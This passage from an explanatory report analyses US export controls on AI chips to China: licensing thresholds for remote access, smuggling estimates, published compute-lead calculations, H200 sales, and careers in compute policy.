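According to Morrison Foerster, the threshold applies to a single data center or to "linked data centers", which share resources and balance workloads over a network as one system. Suppose an operator rents 400 H100s to Chinese companies at each of two sites. Each site provides 6.3 million TPP, which is under the threshold. If the sites are linked, their total of 12.7 million TPP is over the threshold, and the operator's supplier needs a license.

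Several unconnected operators could still each rent 700 H100s to the same Chinese company. Scattered clusters are poorly suited to training one large model but work much better for inference, because each site can answer requests independently. The control is therefore likely to restrict training more than inference, although BIS cited both as reasons for imposing it.

The license requirement also applies after the original sale. A data center that bought chips for European customers and later provides more than the threshold to Chinese customers needs a license for the change of use, even if it had no part in the original export. The usual exemption for foreign products with a small share of American content does not apply.

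Commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products for shoppers or videos for social media users, are exempt. This could greatly affect estimates, because China's largest internet companies run huge recommender systems and also develop language models. The same chips can do both, and a data center operator may find it hard to tell which a customer is running.

#### Existing customers

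Data centers that were already above the threshold when the rule came out have until February 17, 2027 (90 days from November 19, 2026) to obtain a license, and applying by then is not enough. The stated consequence of continuing without a license is "future export restrictions", which could be worse than a fine for a company that needs new chips every year.

The legality of what these data centers did before November is disputed. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's assertions about the legality of past deployments "significant but contestable". Operators can cite the 2009 and 2014 opinions, which they had good reason to rely on. The rented chips count toward a historical estimate of Chinese compute either way, but researchers should be slow to call the rentals evasion.

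The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule, so BIS may not be the best guide to the rule's text. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, said he had never seen a BIS rule that BIS had not written (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*).

### Five more countries

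The same rule requires a license to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. Megaspeed, a Singapore data center operator, is one company that drew attention to the region. Stan reports that US officials suspect it of passing on Nvidia chips. *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (McQue, 2026) describes suspicions that it sold remote access to Chinese companies.

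Buyers with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt from this country requirement, provided the exporter files reports. They are not exempt from § 744.24. The two tests give different answers for a new data center in Malaysia:

| Operator | H100s rented to Chinese companies | License needed? |
|---|---|---|
| American | 700 (11.1 million TPP) | No, but the exporter must report |
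| American | 1,000 (15.8 million TPP) | Yes, because of the end use |
| Malaysian | None | Yes, because of the destination |
| Malaysian | 1,000 (15.8 million TPP) | Yes, for both reasons |

The rule gives American cloud companies an advantage over local ones in Southeast Asia. The Secretary of Commerce can add countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser. The Bureau of Industry and Security warned that governments that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or a lower status in the export control system.

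A license requirement for a country now also affects the chips that companies there design. A foundry making a chip for an outside designer may not know what the finished product is for, and a front company can lie about it. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (January 2025) therefore strengthened the presumption that an advanced logic chip is a 3A090.a data-center chip. Foundries and packaging companies must treat it as one unless they can show otherwise. They could do so if BIS had approved the designer, or if a trusted packager confirmed that the finished chip had fewer than 30 billion transistors (the A100 has 54 billion). The November rule gives designers in countries that face a license requirement fewer ways to overcome the presumption, so a chip start-up in Singapore may now have trouble getting even a harmless design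 made.

### How sellers responded

Within ten days, some suppliers had reportedly gone further than the rule. Stan (2026), in *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms*, relays a CNBC report that sellers of Nvidia chips were refusing to supply neoclouds, companies that specialize in renting out AI chips, if any of their capacity went to Chinese firms. For those sellers' customers, the effective threshold is zero rather than 12,000,000 TPP. If the practice spreads, an estimate that assumes every operator will rent up to the legal limit will be too high.

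A count of licensed sales and lawful rentals would miss smuggled chips. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), an analysis from the research firm SemiAnalysis, estimates that restricted Nvidia chips with a total power demand of more than 1.5 gigawatts ended up in China.

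## How researchers model the rules and what compute policy careers ask for

Policymakers often want a single estimate of how much compute China will get under the chip rules. Most published estimates from 2025 and 2026 come from multiplying a few inputs together. A reader who understands the rules can reproduce these calculations and find which input affects the result most.

### Turning caps into chip counts

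Lennart Heim, a compute researcher then at RAND, published *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* on January 14, 2025, the day after the AI Diffusion Rule took effect. In the opening, which Longterm Wiki reproduces in *RAND Perspectives on AI Safety and Governance*, Heim sets out to summarize the rule, explain how it uses compute to influence the spread of AI, and describe its strategic consequences.

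Heim also analyzed the rule in ChinaTalk's panel discussion *AI Diffusion Export Controls*. He converted the limits from TPP into H100s and compared the country cap of about 50,000 with real clusters, few of which had exceeded 20,000 chips until shortly before then. He also noticed that the rule could reduce paperwork, which a count of the new license requirements would not show. Microsoft had needed a license for every shipment to the United Arab Emirates, and one approval could now cover most of the world.

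The conversions are reliable, but Heim lacked data on whether foreign countries or American cloud companies were buying most of the chips installed abroad. If it was mostly the cloud companies, the country caps would have had little effect, because those companies could apply for the worldwide approval. BIS never enforced the caps, so nobody found out how much effect they would have had.

### Estimating smuggled chips

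CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) estimates that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. The estimate comes from a Monte Carlo simulation, which draws a random value for each uncertain input, calculates a total, and repeats this many times to produce a range. The simulation covers two routes. In one, shell companies buy small batches from resellers in third countries. In the other, smugglers set up real cloud companies abroad, buy large volumes directly from server makers, and send some of the chips on to China.

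The inputs came from press investigations and similar evidence. The paper also found 132 listings for controlled chips on three Chinese marketplaces, which implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s, though it called these data "patchy and likely unreliable". The result extrapolates from known cases, so the range deserves more attention than the median. Smuggled chips could have provided from 1% to 40% of the training compute that China acquired that year.

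Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), from a research group that tracks trends in AI, has a median of 660,000 H100 equivalents and a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. That looks almost five times as high as the CNAS figure, but it covers 2024 and 2025 together and counts H100 equivalents instead of chips. Epoch AI also published a like-for-like comparison, with 90% ranges in brackets:

| | CNAS | Epoch AI |
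|---|---|---|
| Chips, 2024 | 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | 169,000 (66,000–440,000) |
| H100 equivalents, 2024 | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) |
| H100 equivalents, 2025 | No estimate | 480,000 (189,000–1,289,000) |

The two chip counts for 2024 differ by about a quarter. The gap is wider in H100 equivalents because Epoch AI assumes fewer of the chips were older A100s.

Epoch AI estimated the total in two ways and combined the results. One method starts from public allegations of diverted or missing chips, which add up to about 282,000 H100 equivalents. Two cases make up 89% of that. In one, US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of servers, but the indictment explicitly places only $510 million worth in China. The other case involves Megaspeed, which imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors. Nvidia later located about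 86,000 of them, and the missing 50,000 may or may not be in China.

Epoch AI discounts these allegations for error and then scales them up for undetected smuggling. The detection rate is the weakest input in the model, and its median of 25% draws partly on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud. The main text gives a range of 10% to 80%, while a note gives 10% to 60%. With everything else fixed, a 10% rate implies eight times as much smuggling as an 80% rate.

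The other method multiplies the number of Chinese vendors by the number of chips each one sells. For 2024, Epoch AI used ranges of 38 to 150 vendors and 204 to 12,000 chips per vendor. The geometric means of these ranges are about 75 vendors and 1,565 chips per vendor, or about 118,000 chips in total. Epoch AI assumes that about 82% of smuggled chips pass through such vendors, which raises the total to about 144,000. This total is close to the CNAS median but does not independently confirm it, because Epoch AI took both ranges from the CNAS work.

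### How much compute exports would add

In October 2025, the Trump administration was considering sales of the B30A, a planned Nvidia chip with about half the performance of the B300. That month, IFP's *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025) used the CNAS median in a comparison of the new compute that the United States and China would each get in 2026, measured in B300 equivalents.

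IFP expected American companies to produce 6.89 million B300 equivalents, 75% of which would stay in the United States if none went to China. It expected Chinese companies to make 167,000. The United States would therefore have about 31 times as many as China (6,890,000 × 0.75 ÷ 167,000).

If smugglers take 4% of American production, China gains 275,600 and has 442,600 in total. IFP calculated the lead under two assumptions about supply. If supply is elastic, manufacturers make extra chips to replace the smuggled ones and the US total does not change. If it is inelastic, every chip that goes to China leaves fewer for everyone else. The same arithmetic reproduces the export scenarios:

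| Scenario for 2026 | US (millions) | China (millions) | US lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| No exports or smuggling | 5.17 | 0.17 | 31 |
| 4% smuggled, elastic supply | 5.17 | 0.44 | 11.7 |
| 4% smuggled, inelastic supply | 4.96 | 0.44 | 11.2 |
| China buys 26% of Nvidia's planned output, elastic supply | 5.17 | 1.30 | 4.0 |
| China buys 45% of all American AI chips, inelastic supply | 2.84 | 3.27 | 0.9 |

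The arithmetic is correct, but small changes to the inputs change the results a lot. The 167,000 figure is the average of two forecasts for Huawei, China's main AI chip designer, multiplied by 1.5 to include other Chinese companies. The lower forecast alone gives a lead of 56, and the higher one gives 22.

IFP got the 4% figure by treating the 140,000 smuggled chips in the CNAS median as H100s, calculating their share of American production in 2024, and assuming the same share for 2026. But the CNAS model included many A100s. Using its median of 103,000 H100 equivalents lowers the share to about 3% and raises the lead to 14. The low and high ends of the CNAS range for chips give leads of 26 and 3. Still, the assumption of a constant share looks reasonable, since Epoch AI's later estimate of smuggling in 2025 is about 3.5% of the production IFP estimated for that year.

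Estimates also depend on how researchers convert chips to H100 equivalents. A B300 equals 3.8 H100s by TPP, which uses its 4-bit speed, but about 2.5 by 8-bit speed, which Epoch AI's unit uses. In its December 2025 study of Hopper chips, the Institute for Progress found a 21-fold US lead using 8-bit speeds and a 49-fold lead using 4-bit speeds, assuming no exports or smuggling. It mostly used 8-bit speeds because developers were not yet known to train large models at 4 bits.

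IFP also wrote that the B30A would exceed US control thresholds by "more than 18 times". Dividing the chip's expected TPP of 30,000 by the familiar threshold of 4,800 gives only 6.25. According to a note in the study, IFP used the lower threshold of 1,600 for dense chips, which gives 18.75. Both ratios are correct, so anyone quoting one should name the threshold.

### The H200 ceiling and actual sales

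The administration turned down the B30A but allowed the H200. In CNAS's *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026), Janet Egan and James Sanders read BIS's January rule together with a presidential proclamation, issued a day later, that put a 25% import tariff on certain chips. The government can collect the tariff when chips made in Taiwan enter the US for the testing that BIS requires. Only the H200 and AMD's MI325X met the criteria of both documents, so Egan and Sanders assumed BIS would license only those two.

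They estimated that Nvidia had sold two million H200s, 85% of them for use in the United States. The rule's 50% limit then gives:

2,000,000 × 0.85 × 0.50 = 850,000 H200s

Adding the MI325X brings the total to about 890,000 H200 equivalents, more than twice what CNAS expected Chinese factories to make in 2026. The 85% is the least certain input because it is the US share of all AI compute outside China, not a count of H200 shipments. Using 75% instead would lower the H200 figure to 750,000.

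This number is an upper limit on sales, not a forecast. CNAS wrote that China "could" buy this many and described Beijing's mixed signals, but the number is easy to misquote as a prediction.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee later released export records that can be used to check the CNAS ceiling. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) reports that BIS licensed more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for China between December 2025 and May 2026. That total is close to the ceiling, though partly by luck, since the records are in chips and the CNAS figure is in H200 equivalents. The entries are labeled "Approved, not shipped".

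Deliveries were far lower. Brookings' *Ball game's over* (2026) reports that Chinese companies had bought no H200s by mid-May because Beijing objected. In July, Jeffrey Kessler of BIS told Congress that the number shipped was "trivial", according to *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (2026). James's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (2026) reports that limited deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent followed in August. Each company reportedly had US permission for up to 100,000 chips but had to keep most of them outside mainland China.

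Sales then rose before shipments stopped. Ya Libnan's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter ending October 25 and had no plans to ship more. Betz's *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* (2026) reports that Nvidia also left these sales out of its forecast. IFP gives the May 2025 price of an H200 as $40,000 to $55,000. At those prices, $2.4 billion would buy about 44,000 to 60,000 chips, or 5% to 7% of the number licensed. Even at half the lower price, it would buy only 120,000, or 14%.

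Chinese demand was the hardest part to predict. IFP had expected Beijing's restrictions on Nvidia imports to end soon, because Chinese factories could not meet domestic demand. But Beijing kept the H200 out for months. A better model would have treated Chinese import policy as a separate input and included some probability of zero sales.

### What the critics dispute

*Securing the AGI Laurel*, by Barath Harithas of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), warns of "legibility theater", in which analysts measure what is easy to count instead of what matters. Harithas argues that national chip totals matter less than whether China can concentrate enough chips for one company to match the leading American labs. He put the largest US training clusters at about 100,000 processors.

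IFP's own figures support part of this argument. IFP expected China to make 167,000 B300 equivalents in 2026, which have the combined TPP of about 633,000 H100s, enough for six clusters of 100,000. China could therefore have several very large clusters even in the scenario where the United States has 31 times as much new compute. But the chips would have to reach the same few companies. Harithas also accepts that totals will matter more if training a leading model takes millions of chips by 2030.

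IFP cares about total compute because it also supports research experiments and more competing companies, and lets those companies serve more users. Heim made a similar case in a 2025 RAND commentary, which Longterm Wiki summarizes as treating total compute as the main US advantage. This disagreement is about what compute is for, so a better chip count would not settle it.

Some estimates appear to conflict only because they measure different things. Harithas gives the United States a threefold lead in AI processors at the end of 2025, while IFP gives it a 31-fold lead. Harithas counts all the processors each country has and treats every chip equally, whereas IFP counts only new supply in 2026 and weights it by performance. Harithas also credits each H100 with 4 petaflops (4,000 trillion operations per second), about twice its dense 8-bit speed and in line with the sparse speed in Nvidia's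 marketing. Using the dense speed would lower his estimate of the major US labs' computing power from 30 times what China was aiming for in its national network to about 15 times.

The case for looser controls depends more on timelines. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn’t imminent, the Trump administration may be right* (2026) argues that strict controls make sense if AI far beyond human ability is close and only the best American chips can produce it. Otherwise, it says, they shut American companies out of a huge market and help Chinese chipmakers take their place. Brookings thought in February 2026 that progress had hit a wall, but AI models improved rapidly during the rest of the year. Graylin and Rosenwasser recount that BIS's June letter to Anthropic cited a possible way around the cybersecurity safeguards of the company's most capable models.

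The argument about market share does not depend on AI progress reaching a plateau, and it has held up better. In June, Brookings argued that Beijing no longer trusted American suppliers and was willing to accept weaker AI models for a while to build up its own chip industry. Sales in the following months show that the Chinese market was not completely closed, but they were small compared with the amount licensed. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) likewise argues that controls on chips and hardware alone will not stop China from developing advanced AI. Someone can accept all of this and still support the controls if their goal is to slow China down by a year or two.

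Both Brookings articles also wrongly describe the May 2025 announcement on the AI Diffusion Rule as a repeal, but this error barely weakens their arguments.

### Working in compute policy

80,000 Hours' *Technical governance*, a career review from a nonprofit that advises people on high-impact work, opens with Nvidia's quick workaround for the 2022 chip controls. The review concludes that policy organizations need more people who can tell whether a rule will work as intended.

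Compute policy work requires comfort with numbers, an understanding of how AI systems work, some programming, and the ability to explain a compute threshold to a senator's staff. A bachelor's degree in computer science often provides enough technical background. Some US government roles require citizenship and a security clearance, and pay is well below what the same skills earn in industry. 80,000 Hours promotes this career path, so its account of how badly employers need people is partly advocacy.

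80,000 Hours' guide to hardware careers, *AI hardware*, sets a higher bar, saying that the most useful expertise takes years of studying or working with hardware. IAPS's *How Expertise in AI hardware Can Help with AI Governance* credits the guide to Erich Grunewald, who also co-wrote the CNAS smuggling model. In mid-2023, he estimated that the equivalent of only 10 to 20 full-time people were working on compute governance to reduce existential risk, not counting those who forecast AI progress.

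The two reviews name CNAS, CSET, RAND and BIS among the places to work, and 80,000 Hours expects many new regulatory jobs focused on hardware. BIS's budget will affect how many of these jobs it can offer. CNAS urged Congress to grant the White House's request for $313 million for BIS in fiscal year 2026, up from $191 million.

Public biographies show different routes into this work. Heim led compute governance research at the Centre for the Governance of AI (Lawfare's *Lennart Heim*) and later compute research at RAND (Just Security's *Lennart Heim*). Matan Chorev worked in the US government and at research institutions including the Carnegie Endowment before taking over the RAND division that housed Heim's team (RAND's *Matan Chorev Appointed Vice President and Director* (2026)). Chorev's degrees are in political science, law and diplomacy, and cello performance, so not all senior jobs in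 the field require a background in chips.

#### Is export-control literacy a core skill?

The case for treating export-control literacy as core is that the main estimates depend on it. To calculate the H200 ceiling, Egan and Sanders had to notice that the limit was tied to chips used in the United States. They also had to read a tariff proclamation to work out which chips BIS would probably license.

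Knowledge of the rules stays useful even though specific limits, such as the country caps that Heim converted, change quickly. BIS has used TPP since 2023, including in both of its major 2026 rules, and the order in which to read a rule has changed even less.

Trade lawyers know the regulations better than researchers do, and researchers should read their alerts before trusting their own interpretation. But a lawyer's client usually wants to know whether a particular sale is legal, not how many chips a country will have next year. Researchers need to know enough law to ask the right question and be able to do the arithmetic to answer it.

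Export-control literacy is a core skill for people who estimate chip supply or help design controls, and useful background for most others in the field. Much of compute governance needs little export law. Grunewald's guide includes forecasting AI progress, monitoring large training runs and designing security features for chips. An engineer working on a way to verify a chip's location can leave most of the EAR to someone else. But CNAS wants BIS to make location checks a condition of some licenses, and someone who knows the rules would have to write that condition.

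### Practice with public documents

80,000 Hours recommends BlueDot Impact's course on frontier AI governance, which takes six days full time, and the free career guides at Emerging Tech Policy. It also suggests that a single substantial, widely read analysis can establish a newcomer as a credible voice. These exercises could lead to one:

1. Choose a data-center chip released since 2023 and calculate its TPP and performance density from the manufacturer's specifications. To check your method, repeat it for a chip in CSET's 2023 table.
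2. Recalculate IFP's 31-fold lead using CNAS's estimate that China will make the equivalent of 390,000 H200s in 2026. Converting by TPP gives about 103,000 B300 equivalents and a lead of about 50. Then work out why two estimates that both draw on SemiAnalysis and Bloomberg differ so much.
3. Run the CNAS smuggling model, which its authors published as an online notebook. Halve one input at a time and record which one changes the median most.
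4. Make a table of H200 sales to China with separate columns for chips applied for, licensed, ordered and delivered. Give every figure a date and a source, and leave a cell empty if no source fits it.
5. Write a public comment on the November 2026 rule before the January deadline. A useful one could ask how a data center should count chips that a Chinese customer uses for both an exempt recommender system and a language model, and show how the answer changes the total for a cluster of 1,000 H100s.
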